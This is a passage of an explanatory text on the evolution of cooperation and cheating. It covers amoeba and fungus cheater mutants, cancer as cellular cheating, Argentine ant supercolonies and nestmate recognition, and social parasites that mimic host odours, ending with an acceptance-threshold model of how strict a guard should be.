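A mutant that can't fruit might spread by cheating, or because the same mutation helps it in some other way. To find out which, Walker and her colleagues evolved amoebae without letting them reach the multicellular stage. Non-fruiters hardly increased, so their advantage in the original experiment probably came from cheating during that stage.

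A similar experiment with another clone gave a more mixed result. In *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity in synthetic lifecycles?*, Inglis, Ryu and colleagues (2017) isolated nine non-fruiting mutants, but only two of them took more than their share of the spores. The researchers then mixed one of these cheaters with normal cells at a ratio of 1 to 99 and varied how the amoebae grew and spread.

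The cheater failed to spread when the amoebae grew outwards from one point and the next generation came from a single spot on the plate. It spread when the researchers scattered the cells and collected spores from many places. But it increased most when growth started from one point and the spores came from many places, which should have produced intermediate relatedness. The mutant also grew faster than normal cells, and this helped it most when the amoebae were expanding across the plate. Keeping relatives together can therefore control one kind of cheating while leaving a clone vulnerable to mutants that multiply faster.

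The fungus *Neurospora crassa* allows a more direct comparison of high and low relatedness. In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) evolved one variant that could fuse with other individuals and one that could not. Spore production fell in every line that could fuse, by an average of threefold, because cheating mutants invested less in the rest of the body and competed better after fusing with non-cheaters. Cooperation remained high in the lines that could not fuse.

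### How much relatedness keeps cheaters out

An earlier study from the same laboratory as Kuzdzal-Fick's estimated how much relatedness is enough to stop one destructive cheater. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007), in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, used a mutant that lacks a working copy of a gene called *fbxA*. It takes more than its share of the spores in mixed groups but produces few or none alone. They measured relatedness as

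*r* = (*p*<sub>group</sub> − *p*)/(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the mutant's frequency in the whole population and *p*<sub>group</sub> is its frequency in the groups that mutant cells join. When the mutant is rare, *p* is close to zero and *r* is simply the share of mutants in those groups. A higher *r* means that mutants are more often grouped with one another, so they have fewer normal cells to exploit and their groups make fewer spores.

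Gilbert and his colleagues multiplied the mutant's advantage within each mixture by the number of spores the mixture produced, and found that the mutant could not invade if relatedness was above about 0.25. They estimated relatedness in wild fruiting bodies at 0.86 or higher with one method and 0.975 with another. They also grew 3,316 spores from 95 wild fruiting bodies, and every spore developed normally.

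The threshold of 0.25 applies only to this mutant. A cheater that does better alone can invade at higher relatedness. Gilbert and his co-authors considered a rare mutant that avoids the stalk completely in mixed groups. In their model a quarter of the cells in a normal fruiting body die, so a normal cell has a 75% chance of becoming a spore. Suppose a fraction *a* of the mutant's fruiting bodies contain no other clone, and that it loses a fraction *k* of its normal spore production in those. It spreads if

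0.75*a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*) > 0.75

which simplifies to *k* < (1/*a* − 1)/3. In their two samples, 77% and 92% of wild fruiting bodies contained a single clone. With those values of *a*, the mutant can spread only if it loses less than about 10% or 3% of its spores when alone.

High relatedness therefore excludes the most destructive cheaters but not those that develop normally on their own. Researchers have found more than 100 genes whose loss lets amoebae cheat and still form fruiting bodies on their own. Some of these mutants have other weaknesses. Amoebae without the adhesion gene *csaA* are less sticky, so on laboratory agar they slip towards the back of the slug, where cells become spores, but on soil they don't stick well enough to join the group.

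Relatedness may be high in the wild mainly because amoebae grow in patches. Jahan, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity*, report that founding spores need to be only a couple of millimetres apart to produce patches of close relatives in the laboratory. The amoebae also have surface proteins that bind best to matching proteins on other cells, and in one experiment these kept a non-fruiting cheater out of the final fruiting body. But different clones of *D. discoideum* still mix fairly freely, so this recognition is at most a partial defence.

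### Starting again from one cell

Most animals and plants begin each generation as a single cell. A new cheater can exploit its neighbours in the body where it arises, but if it gets into an egg or spore, every cell of the next body inherits the mutation. Jahan and her colleagues point out that the cheater benefits for only one generation, because its descendants have only other cheaters around them.

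Sara Fox, who co-wrote the 2011 study, measured how often non-fruiters arise when selection has little effect. She restarted each of 90 lines of amoebae 70 times from a single randomly chosen cell. After about 90,000 opportunities for a mutation, some lines could cheat their ancestor, but none had lost the ability to fruit.

The mutation formula gives an upper limit on the rate. If one division in 30,000 produced a non-fruiter, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 90,000 divisions ((1 − 1/30,000)<sup>90,000</sup>), so the true rate is probably lower. If non-fruiters arose at that limit and had no advantage over normal cells, they would make up about 0.2% of a clone after 60 rounds of division, by which point the clone would weigh as much as a blue whale. ScienceBlog gives the researchers' figure as 0.003%, which is about the limit for a single division. Neither share would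 threaten cooperation. According to WashU's *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, the team calculated that amoebae descended from one cell could safely divide for 100 generations or more.

Restarting from one cell has disadvantages. The organism must rebuild its whole body each generation, whereas a plant that spreads by tubers starts with many cells. A harmful mutation in the founding cell also affects the entire new body. Fox's lines accumulated such mutations because she chose the founders at random, so selection could remove only the most severe ones. In nature, competition between the resulting bodies can remove more. Resetting AI copies to a saved state similarly discards changes that arose in individual copies, but any fault in the saved state passes to every new copy.

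### Tumours as cheating cells

Starting each generation from a single cell does not protect a body from mutations that arise as it grows. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as a breakdown of five kinds of cooperation between cells.

| What cells normally do | How cancer cells cheat |
|---|---|
| Divide only when the body needs new cells | Keep dividing |
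| Die when damaged or no longer needed | Survive |
| Mature into specialised types | Remain immature and form disorganised masses |
| Share oxygen and nutrients | Draw in blood vessels and take more than their share |
| Maintain the material around them | Break it down and invade other tissue |

Aktipis and her colleagues use "cheating" to mean breaking a shared rule in a way that increases a cell's own reproduction. They do not mean that cells have evolved a strategy for becoming cancerous. Selection inside the body favours cells that leave more descendants there, even if the body later dies, usually along with the tumour. Like the raider ant mutants, tumour cells can spread even if they match their neighbours at nearly every gene.

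Body size and cancer risk have almost no correlation across mammal species, although the mutation formula suggests that large animals should get far more cancer because they have more cells and more cell divisions. Biologists call this Peto's paradox. Large species must therefore have fewer dangerous mutations per cell, or better ways to stop mutant cells from multiplying. Within a species, size does make some difference, and larger dogs and taller people have somewhat higher cancer rates than smaller ones.

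### Limits on division and early reproductive cells

Animal cells have several checks on division. A cell that starts dividing abnormally may permanently stop dividing or destroy itself. Tissues also contain a small pool of stem cells that can divide indefinitely, but the more specialised cells they produce usually divide only a limited number of times. A mutation in a cell with few divisions left can therefore produce only a small clone, unless the mutation removes the limit.

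These limits make growth and repair harder. De and Vibishan (2026), in *A mechanistic interpretation of patterns in mutation risk across biological scales*, simulated a tissue growing from one cell to a target size. At the fastest rate of specialisation they tested, 100 dividing cells produce an average of 28 daughters at the same stage and 172 at the next. At the slowest rate, they produce 172 at the same stage and 28 at the next. If every cell becomes fully specialised before the tissue reaches its target size, none can divide and the tissue stops growing.

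In the same model, fast specialisation also led cells to accumulate more mutations, because it changes both how many cells can divide and how often they must divide. Limiting division can therefore restrict the spread of each mutant without reducing the total number of mutations. De and Vibishan note that direct evidence for this kind of cancer protection in real tissues is still lacking.

Many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm early in development. A mutant cell that arises later in the skin or liver cannot enter the next generation, however well it competes within the body. But other tissues generally cannot replace lost reproductive cells, whereas a plant can grow new flowers from many of its shoots. Early separation also does not stop a tumour from killing the animal.

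### A tumour that outlived its dog

Canine transmissible venereal tumour began in one dog thousands of years ago and is still alive. Living cancer cells pass between dogs during mating and grow in the new host, so the tumour never has to go through an egg or sperm. Like the Cape honeybee lineage, it is a clone that survives by spreading to new hosts.

*Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* dates the cancer's origin to about 11,000 years ago, while the later review *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* gives a range of 4,000 to 8,500 years ago. The tumour's main genome still descends from the dog in which the cancer arose, but the tumour has at least five times acquired new mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures, from dogs it infected. Mitochondria have their own DNA, and selection has removed harmful mutations from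 the acquired DNA.

The host's main remaining defence is to destroy the tumour with its immune system. The tumour typically grows for one to three months, then stops growing or shrinks, and usually disappears after three to nine months. *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* notes that the tumour rarely spreads through the body or kills, except in puppies and dogs with weak immune systems. A temporary infection is enough for the lineage to survive if the dog mates before its immune system destroys the tumour.

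An immune system takes energy to maintain and can attack healthy tissue by mistake. The inflammation it causes can also promote tumour growth.

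## Argentine ants: cooperation through a shared odour

Clones can come into conflict even though they are nearly identical, whereas Argentine ant (*Linepithema humile*) workers share nests, food and brood with huge numbers of ants to which they are hardly related. They also kill other Argentine ants that live a few dozen metres away. The ants they accept have the same chemical label on their bodies as their own.

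### Supercolonies

The Argentine ant is a brown insect about two millimetres long that people have accidentally carried from South America to other continents. A colony can have thousands of nests, and ants move freely between them. Each nest contains many queens, about one for every hundred workers. Young queens usually mate in the nest where they grew up, then stay there or walk to a nearby nest, so the colony can keep spreading without splitting up. Biologists call a colony a supercolony when it is so large that ants from its most distant nests could never meet. Fewer than 1% of ant species form supercolonies, according to *Behavioral Interactions in Two Ant Species in The Southeast United States*, but many of the most invasive species do.

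*Evolution of supercolonies* (Giraud, Pedersen and Keller, 2002) described an Argentine ant supercolony that stretched about 6,000 km along the coast from Italy to Atlantic Spain. The entomologist Mark Moffett reports that the same supercolony covers 1,000 km of California, where it might contain a trillion ants, and 2,800 km of Australia. Ants from Europe, Japan and California don't attack one another. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* explains that they probably descend from a single introduction.

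These distances exaggerate how much the ants cooperate. Heller (2006) points out that ants interact only with neighbours they can reach on foot, and that the associations important for local spread are tens of metres across. Helanterä (2022), in *Supercolonies of ants*, likewise finds no clear organisation above local groups of nests. Ants in Italy exchange no food or brood with ants in Spain, though they would accept one another if someone put them together.

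### How an ant recognises a nestmate

Ants identify colony members mainly by the waxy cuticular hydrocarbons on their bodies, which also stop them drying out. Recognition takes several steps:

1. Each ant produces a blend of hydrocarbons that depends partly on her genes. Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamics and genetic structure of Argentine ant supercolonies in their native range*, identified 24 of these compounds in Argentine ants. Supercolonies differed mostly in the amount of each.
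2. Ants transfer hydrocarbons when they touch or groom one another and, in many species, when they pass liquid food from mouth to mouth (trophallaxis). This mixes the individual blends into a colony odour.
3. A young worker learns the colony odour soon after she emerges as an adult. What she retains is called a template, and it can change as the odour changes.
4. When she meets another ant, she touches it with her antennae, and her nervous system compares its odour with the template.
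5. If the two are similar enough, she accepts the other ant. If the difference exceeds some threshold, she may retreat, threaten or attack.

In South Africa's Western Cape, Argentine ants seldom fought unless one came from a particular nest at Elim. *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant* reports that this nest's hydrocarbons differed markedly from those of all the other nests. Once hydrocarbons differ enough to provoke fighting, a larger difference may do little to make it fiercer. Vogel and colleagues compared six native supercolonies and found no link between how much two of them differed chemically and how fiercely their workers fought, though six is a small sample.

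### Why workers seldom favour closer kin

Mixing hides most of the differences between families in the same colony. Suppose one compound makes up 70% of the blend in one family and 30% in another family of the same size. If nine tenths of each ant's coating comes from the common mixture, which averages 50%, the two families end up at 52% and 48%. A neighbouring colony that averages 20% is still easy to tell apart from both.

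Selection may also act against family labels. Nestmates would be more likely to attack an ant with an unusual odour, and workers that sorted the brood by family would have less time to feed it. In a single-family nest, a worker can help her relatives simply by helping every ant with the colony's odour.

Moffett, Garnier and colleagues (2021), in *Ant colonies*, write that workers can tell a queen from a soldier or an ordinary worker but cannot recognise individuals, and that they have no favourites apart from the queen. One exception is the black ant *Formica fusca*, whose nests often have several queens. In an experiment described in the University of Oulu's *Ants avoid reproductive competition with close relatives*, queens laid more eggs when they smelled another queen from their nest, but fewer if she was a close relative. d'Ettorre (2022), in *The evolutionary puzzle of supercolonies*,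 also mentions ant larvae that eat eggs selectively, apparently using chemicals on the eggs that reveal kinship. Some information about kinship therefore survives the mixing, even if most workers don't act on it.

### The aggression tests

An Argentine ant from San Diego is safe in a San Francisco nest, but in Argentina an ant may be torn apart in a nest 200 metres from her own. In 2000, Neil Tsutsui and his colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, compared the ants' DNA to try to explain the difference. *Success of Introduced Argentine Ants Tied to Reduced Genetic Variation* (McDonald, 2000) reports that they found twice as much genetic diversity in Argentina as in California. They concluded that the Californian ants had gone through a genetic bottleneck, in which a small number of founders brought only a few of the species' gene variants. The founders' descendants were so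 similar that they treated one another as members of the same colony.

Giraud and colleagues tested this idea in Europe. They collected ants at 33 sites, put one worker from each of two sites in a small vial for ten minutes, and scored the encounter from 0 (no interest) to 5 (prolonged fighting). In 98% of 1,151 trials, the ants either fought vigorously or showed no hostility at all. The results divided the sites into two supercolonies, a main one and a smaller one with three sites in eastern Spain. Ants from the same supercolony never fought, while 235 of the 241 trials between ants from different supercolonies led to a death.

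The hostility was just as strong after both groups had spent 18 months in the same laboratory conditions. No worker lives that long, so all the ants in the final tests had grown up there. This is good evidence that the labels are largely inherited. Within the supercolony, the ants showed no sign of distinguishing nestmates from workers from other nests. Workers from different sites touched each other with their antennae an average of 9.1 times per trial, compared with 9.4 for workers from the same nest.

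The genetic results didn't fit a severe bottleneck. European ants had only 28% fewer gene variants than native ants, which implies at least 6 to 13 founding queens. Giraud and colleagues instead proposed "genetic cleansing", in which selection removes rare recognition labels. In a new habitat with few enemies, nests become crowded and workers from different colonies meet often. If 60% of the surrounding colonies have one label and 10% have another, a colony with the first label fights in 40% of its encounters, while a colony with the second fights in 90%. The second colony loses more workers and raises fewer young, so the common label becomes even more common.

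A bottleneck should remove variants from all genes about equally, whereas cleansing should remove them mainly from recognition genes. Giraud and colleagues favoured cleansing partly because ants from different sites within the main supercolony never fought, even though they differed considerably in their genes. But the researchers did not directly measure the recognition genes.

### Supercolonies in the native range

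*Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant* (Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues, 2006) found that native populations also consisted of supercolonies, typically 25 to 500 metres across. This contradicts both explanations, which assume that Argentine ants lived in family colonies before people moved them. In the native populations, nestmates were no more closely related to each other than to other ants in their supercolony, and the same was true in six introduced populations.

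Earlier studies could have mistaken supercolonies for families because they sampled several at once. Suppose a gene variant has a frequency of 80% in one supercolony and 20% in a neighbouring one of the same size, which makes 50% across both. An ant that carries a copy has an 80% chance of living in the first supercolony, so the chance that a gene copy from a nestmate matches hers is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Because this is higher than 50%, nestmates look like relatives even if ants mate at random within each supercolony. In three native populations, Pedersen and colleagues initially calculated relatedness values between 0.06 and 0.39, which fell to zero when they corrected for this effect.

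Introduction to new regions therefore seems to have changed the size of supercolonies more than the way the ants live. A colony that met few rivals could have kept growing. *The diminutive supercolony* (2004) found 47 gene variants and strong aggression between colonies in the southeastern United States, but 23 variants and no aggression in California. More colonies may have reached the Southeast, though a population bottleneck in California would produce the same pattern. In *Genetic divergence and aggressiveness within a supercolony of the invasive ant* (2022), Sanmartín-Villar, Cruz da Silva and colleagues still describe the origin of the vast supercolonies as debated.

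### Fighting at the borders

California has more than one supercolony. *When supercolonies collide* (Thomas, Payne-Makris and colleagues, 2006) reports on 16 places where they meet. The researchers visited nine of these places every week for six months and saw intense fighting throughout, often with many deaths. Moffett estimates that more than a million ants die at such borders each month.

Argentine ants from different supercolonies stay hostile even when they have met before or eat the same food. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* explains that ants from either side of a shared border are more aggressive than ants from distant sites that have never met, because earlier fights make workers readier to attack. Its field experiment found no significant drop in aggression when ants from different supercolonies ate the same food.

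Thomas and colleagues also found few or no genes crossing the borders, which counts against the idea that supercolonies form when separate colonies fuse. Workers attack foreign males and queens as well as foreign workers, so supercolonies rarely interbreed. Jaquiéry, Vogel and Keller (2005) found no mixed ancestry in 332 ants from the area where the two European supercolonies meet, although some opposing nests were less than 30 metres apart.

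### Are supercolonies stable?

*Unicolonial ants* (Helanterä, Strassmann and colleagues, 2009) argues that large supercolonies are an evolutionary dead end. Workers inherited their helping behaviour from ancestors that lived in families, and they keep helping after the colony has grown so large that their relatedness to the young they raise is close to zero. Kin selection then no longer maintains the behaviour.

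Cooperation could then break down in two ways. A gene variant that makes larvae more likely to become queens could spread, leaving too few workers. Harmful mutations that affect only workers could also accumulate, because less capable workers would no longer reduce their own relatives' reproduction more than that of other ants.

The ant family tree offers some support for this argument. Supercolonial species are scattered at the tips of separate branches, as they would be if supercolonies evolved repeatedly but the species that formed them died out before producing many others. This evidence is indirect, because the same pattern could appear if supercolonies had simply evolved recently.

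The main reply is that relatedness should be measured against the ants a colony competes with. Vogel and colleagues mapped 11 supercolonies along 3 km of road in Argentina. Average relatedness between nestmates was 0.02 measured against the rest of their supercolony, but 0.30 against all 11. If a selfish variant weakens one supercolony, neighbouring supercolonies can take over its territory, and the variant disappears along with the supercolony that carried it.

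Such replacements may be frequent. Of the 12 supercolonies found along the road in 1999, only one was still there in 2005, which implies about a third disappear each year. But Vogel and colleagues think selfish variants spread too slowly to explain these losses. With this much turnover, selection could often act between supercolonies, but the turnover is not evidence that selection has removed any cheaters.

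This reply is much weaker for the huge introduced supercolonies. Their queens travel on foot and males rarely fly more than a few hundred metres, so most ants compete only with members of their own supercolony. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that kin selection does not significantly help maintain these societies, and that selfish variants have more opportunity to spread in them.

d'Ettorre describes two other ways in which kin selection might still operate. Extended families might persist in groups of neighbouring nests, though Pedersen and colleagues found no sign of this in introduced Argentine ants. Workers might also help close relatives early in adult life, before ants move between nests, in which case samples of adult workers would underestimate the relatedness that matters.

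The invasive supercolonies haven't existed long enough to settle the question. Argentine ants reached the United States in the 1890s, and queens live for about a year, so they have had roughly 130 generations there. A one-in-a-million selfish variant with a 10% advantage would need about 145 generations to make up half of the gene copies, as would the mutant cell with the same rarity and advantage. With a 1% advantage, the variant would need nearly 1,400. It would also have to spread across hundreds of kilometres, mostly on foot. In Gibson and Krapf's interview *A multi-level look at the social evolution of ant supercolonies*, Helanterä says biologists need to study the whole lives of supercolonies, including why some grow and others die.

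### Shared labels and shared interests

Argentine ants show that a very large society can stay peaceful without close kinship, at least for a century or so. Peace also benefits the colonies directly. Giraud and colleagues cite experiments in which colonies with non-aggressive neighbours ended up with more workers than those with aggressive ones.

A shared odour doesn't give ants the same genetic interests. A larva that became a queen at the colony's expense would smell like any other member, so workers would have no reason to attack her. Workers also can't use odour to exclude an outsider that has acquired the colony's smell. Neighbouring supercolonies might both gain from a truce, since each would lose fewer workers, but their different odours keep them fighting at the borders.

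## Social parasites that pass as nestmates

A shared odour lets barely related Argentine ants live together peacefully, but it also admits any animal that acquires it. A social parasite lives off the labour of a colony that is not its own. *Variation in Butterfly Larval Acoustics* (Sala, Casacci and colleagues, 2014) puts the number of arthropod species that are social parasites of ants at about 10,000. The Cape honeybee clone exploits bees of its own species, but many other social parasites belong to a different species from their hosts, so the workers that raise them are not helping relatives.

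### Matching the colony's odour

An intruder can get past the odour check in three ways. Some species make hydrocarbons that match those of their hosts (chemical mimicry). Others pick up hydrocarbons by touching their hosts (chemical camouflage). Still others carry so few hydrocarbons that a worker has almost nothing to compare with the colony odour she has learned (chemical insignificance). Insignificance may work because every colony has young members with little odour. Newly emerged workers of the buff-tailed bumblebee, for example, give off less than a fifth as much scent as workers at least three days old, and a colony that attacked them would destroy its own workforce.

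A parasite that makes the host's odour itself (mimicry) can be accepted at first contact, but only by hosts that have that odour. Camouflage, in which the parasite picks up the odour from its hosts, can work in any colony but requires getting close to a worker first. *Initial parasitic behaviour of the temporary social parasitic ant Polyrhachis lamellidens* describes how a newly mated queen of that species finds a host worker, mounts it and rubs its whole body before she invades the nest. Many parasites use more than one method, and some also imitate signals other than odour.

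### Caterpillars that ants carry home

Large blue butterflies of the genus *Phengaris* (*Maculinea* in many papers) lay their eggs on plants near the nests of *Myrmica* ants. The caterpillar feeds on the plant until it reaches 1–2% of its final weight, then drops to the ground. Its surface chemicals resemble those of an ant larva, and a passing worker carries it to the colony's brood chambers. It stays there for 11 to 23 months. Caterpillars of the "predatory" species eat the ants' brood. Those of the "cuckoo" species beg like ant larvae, and workers feed them mouth to mouth.

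The match in odour is only rough at first. Within a few days, caterpillars of the cuckoo species *P. rebeli* secrete more hydrocarbons, which make them smell more like their usual host, *Myrmica schencki*, and less like other *Myrmica* species. The difference matters most when food is short. In one experiment, researchers put colonies of several *Myrmica* species, in which the caterpillars had been growing well, on a starvation diet for four weeks. More caterpillars survived with *M. schencki* than with any other species, and in most colonies of the other species they all died.

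Workers treat these caterpillars better than their own brood, and odour doesn't explain why. If something disturbs the nest, workers rescue the caterpillars first. In a famine, they kill their own larvae and feed them to the caterpillars, as the biologist Jeremy Thomas told Science News in *Caterpillar noise tricks ants into service*. But ant queens treat a caterpillar as a rival queen, according to *CATERPILLARS MAKE NOISES LIKE ANTS*.

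Barbero, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Queen ants make distinctive sounds*, investigated sound as the explanation. *Myrmica* ants make faint scratching noises by rubbing a spike on the abdomen against a ridged patch. The team used miniature microphones to record 11 queens and 13 workers of *M. schencki*, along with ten *P. rebeli* caterpillars and four pupae, and played the recordings to workers in laboratory colonies. Workers stood on the speaker in the hunched posture they use to guard valuable objects much more often when they heard a queen than when they heard another worker. The sounds of the butterfly pupae had the same effect as those of queens. The caterpillar sounds had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, so the evidence is weaker for caterpillars, the stage that the ants feed.

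The imitation is also far from exact. Caterpillars and pupae produce about 13 pulses a second, compared with about 35 for queens and 39 for workers. Their sounds are closer to a queen's than to a worker's mainly because of their lower pitch.

Sala and colleagues ran similar tests with two other large blues that share the host *Myrmica scabrinodis*. They put ten workers in a box with two speakers under a thin layer of soil. In some trials one speaker played an insect's sound and the other white noise, and in others the speakers played the sounds of different insects. Over 81 trials with nine colonies, every insect sound attracted more friendly behaviour than the noise did. Workers responded most strongly to the sounds of cuckoo caterpillars already living in a nest and predatory caterpillars that had not yet met any ants. But in 54% of the responses workers just walked to the speaker, and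 in only 9% they guarded it. The tests show that the sounds attract workers, but they don't show whether workers feed noisier caterpillars more.

Sound and odour seem to play different roles. Researchers could not tell apart the sounds made by queens of three *Myrmica* species, so one imitation could work in nests of all three, whereas a caterpillar's odour has to match a particular host. The parasitic ant *Myrmica karavajevi* also uses both sound and odour. Its queens sound more like host queens than like host workers, according to *The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms*.

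Passing as a member of the colony can also endanger a parasite. *The effect of queen ants on the survival of Maculinea arion larvae* reports that caterpillars of one predatory species died nearly three times as often in nests with ant queens. When a queen is present, workers attack large larvae that would otherwise become new queens. The caterpillars grow through that size range in their first ten days in the nest, when most attacks on them occur.

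### Captives that learn their captors' odour

A parasite doesn't have to match its hosts if the hosts learn the parasite's odour as their own. Slave-making ants achieve this by stealing brood. *Comparative analyses of caste, sex, and developmental stage-specific transcriptomes* describes the cycle. A young slave-maker queen enters a nest of a closely related species and kills or drives out the resident queen and, in many species, all the adult workers. Workers that later emerge from the captured brood raise her offspring. Her worker daughters can't nurse brood or forage, so they raid other nests for more host brood.

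In three North American slave-making species of *Temnothorax*, a nest has only about five slave-maker workers on average, while a host nest has around 50. *Species-specific genes under selection characterize the co-evolution of slavemaker and host lifestyles* notes that one of the three, *T. americanus*, makes up for its small numbers partly with a chemical that panics the hosts and prevents an orderly evacuation.

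Ants learn their colony's odour as young adults, so ants that are stolen as pupae and emerge in the raiders' nest learn an odour that includes their captors' own. Their recognition system is working normally, so they feed and clean their captors as they would their own nestmates.

The same process unites captives from different nests. Torres and Tsutsui (2016), in *The Effect of Social Parasitism by Polyergus breviceps on the Nestmate Recognition*, compared free-living colonies of the ant *Formica altipetens* with groups held by the slave-maker *Polyergus breviceps*. The captive groups had more varied genes and surface chemicals, probably because the raiders take pupae from several neighbouring colonies each season. Ants that would have been foreigners to one another as free adults therefore work together for a species unrelated to any of them.

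### Workers that kill their own queen

Many parasitic ant queens kill the host queen themselves. *Frequent Queen Replacement and Presence of Unrelated Queens* lists stinging, "throttling" and cutting off her head or antennae among the methods. In November 2025, Taku Shimada, Keizo Takasuka and colleagues described another method in *Current Biology*, in which the intruder gets the host workers to kill their queen. The observations came from amateur ant-keepers in Japan. Myrmecological News Blog's *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius* (2026) reports that about 20 years ago Shimada first saw workers kill their queen after such an intrusion.

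Tomma (2025), in *Watch an invading queen ant trick workers into killing their mother*, follows a queen of the parasitic species *Lasius orientalis* as she takes over a captive colony of *L. flavus*:

1. Shimada kept her overnight with some *L. flavus* workers, and she acquired their odour.
2. She entered the colony the next day. Some workers fed her, and she flicked away the few that attacked.
3. Hours later, she found the host queen and sprayed her with fluid from her abdomen. The workers became agitated and began to attack their mother.
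4. She sprayed the host queen 15 or 16 times within 20 hours (reports differ), and the attacks became more violent.
5. After four days the host queen was dead, and the workers had torn her body in half.
6. The intruder began to lay eggs after about ten days. A year later, all of the roughly 3,000 workers in the colony were her own offspring.

A queen of a second species, *L. umbratus*, needed less time. She seized a *L. japonicus* worker and rubbed it over her body to pick up its odour, then sprayed the host queen only twice. According to Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide*, the workers killed their queen within half a day.

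The fluid is probably formic acid, which some ants use in defence, but nobody has tested whether formic acid alone has this effect. Takasuka thinks the fluid makes workers mistake their mother for a threat. It might do this by hiding her usual odour, or it might provoke attacks on anything that carries it. Spraying queens and ordinary nestmates with synthetic formic acid, and with a harmless liquid for comparison, would help distinguish between these explanations. The published account is based on a small number of captive colonies, so we can't tell from it how often the method succeeds in the wild. Christine Johnson, a behavioural ecologist who was not involved in the study, told Science News that workers may accept a new queen without adopting her young.

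The method seems to have evolved twice, because *L. orientalis* and *L. umbratus* became parasites independently. *L. reginae*, a closer relative of *L. umbratus*, throttles the host queen instead.

### Cuckoo bumblebees

Cuckoo bumblebees have no workers, and the females lack the pollen baskets that other bumblebees have on their hind legs. A female therefore needs another species' workers to raise her young. She comes out of hibernation after her hosts have started to nest, finds a young colony by its scent, and kills or subdues its queen.

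A parasitic female's chances of taking over a colony depend heavily on how many workers it has. Researchers let single females of *Bombus vestalis* enter laboratory colonies of the buff-tailed bumblebee. The females took over all nine colonies with five workers and about two thirds of the nine with 20, but the workers killed the female in all four colonies with 50. Larger colonies are riskier to enter but can raise more of the parasite's young, so the researchers suggest that she should choose colonies with about 10 to 15 workers.

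Some cuckoo bumblebees produce hydrocarbons that closely match those of their host. Others rely more on a chemical that repels workers. Once inside the nest, a *B. vestalis* female kills mainly the older workers, which are the most likely to lay their own eggs and eat hers.

The parasite then has to keep the remaining host workers from breeding. *How the social parasitic bumblebee Bombus bohemicus sneaks into power of reproduction* reports that females of this species adjust their odour to that of the host queen, which keeps the queen's fertility signal in the nest after she has gone. In laboratory tests, young host workers under a parasite's direct influence did not develop their ovaries normally.

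Host workers are also less aggressive in parasitised colonies. *Born in an Alien Nest* gives two possible reasons, which could both be true. The parasite may have killed the most aggressive workers, or the survivors may have grown used to a mixed odour. Ants raised in laboratory groups of two species likewise become more tolerant of foreign odours.

### How strict a guard should be

Workers could keep out more parasites by attacking any animal that smells slightly unusual, but nestmates vary too, so the workers would also attack more of their own colony. In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve published a set of models of this trade-off. His guard model concerns the threshold at which a worker treats an arrival's odour as foreign. A stricter threshold rejects more intruders and more nestmates. The best threshold is the one with the lowest average cost per arrival:

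cost = (1 − *q*) × *R* × *C*<sub>R</sub> + *q* × *A* × *C*<sub>A</sub>

Here *q* is the share of arrivals that are intruders, *R* is the share of nestmates the worker rejects, and *A* is the share of intruders she accepts. *C*<sub>R</sub> and *C*<sub>A</sub> are the losses from rejecting one nestmate and accepting one intruder.

Suppose a strict threshold rejects 20% of nestmates and admits 5% of intruders, a moderate one rejects 5% and admits 20%, and a lenient one rejects 1% and admits 50%. If 10 of 1,000 arrivals are intruders, the moderate threshold rejects 49.5 nestmates and admits two intruders on average. If each rejected nestmate counts as 1 unit of harm and each admitted intruder as 10, the total is 49.5 + 20, or about 70. The table gives the total harm per 1,000 arrivals in five situations, with the lowest in bold.

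| Intruders per 1,000 arrivals | Cost of rejecting a nestmate | Cost of admitting an intruder | Strict | Moderate | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 203 | 70 | **60** |
| 50 | 1 | 10 | 215 | **148** | 260 |
| 200 | 1 | 10 | **260** | 440 | 1,008 |
| 10 | 1 | 200 | **298** | 450 | 1,010 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 975 | 338 | **298** |

Workers should be stricter when intruders are common or very harmful, and more lenient when rejecting a nestmate greatly harms the colony. If intruders are rare enough, a colony can do best with a threshold that lets half of them in.

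Honeybee guards adjust in the predicted direction. When many foreign bees tried to enter a hive, the guards became stricter within 15 minutes. They accepted 43% of foreign bees, down from 67%, but also accepted fewer of their own nestmates, 55% instead of 83%.

Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, reviewed 361 papers that cite Reeve's work. Of the 45 that tested its predictions directly, 79.5% agreed with them, 11.4% partly agreed and 9.1% disagreed. Reeve is a co-author of the review, and a count of papers doesn't measure how large the effects were, but studies of many kinds of animal support the general pattern.

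In one exception, paper wasps whose nests contained a parasitic wasp accepted more intruders and also rejected more nestmates. They should have become stricter, because they met more outsiders. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a rise in both suggests that the parasite had made the wasps worse at telling nestmates from intruders.

Good mimicry also makes a strict threshold less useful. Suppose the 50 intruders in the table's second row smell exactly like nestmates. The strict threshold then rejects only 20% of them, the same as for nestmates, and the total harm becomes 590, 523 and 505. The lenient threshold is now best, although the parasites are as common and as harmful as before. A strict threshold could even help the *Lasius* queens if their spray works by changing the host queen's odour, because a smaller change would be enough to make her workers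 attack.

### How hosts fight back

Hosts can also change the odour the parasite must match. Local populations of one large blue butterfly and its *Myrmica* hosts appear to be in an evolutionary arms race, in which changes in the ants' hydrocarbons favour matching changes in the butterfly's. If colonies differ in odour, a caterpillar with a fixed odour will match some of them poorly. Such variation gives little protection against a parasite that takes its odour from the colony it enters. Bumblebee workers also change their odour after *B. bohemicus* takes over, but by then they have lost their queen.

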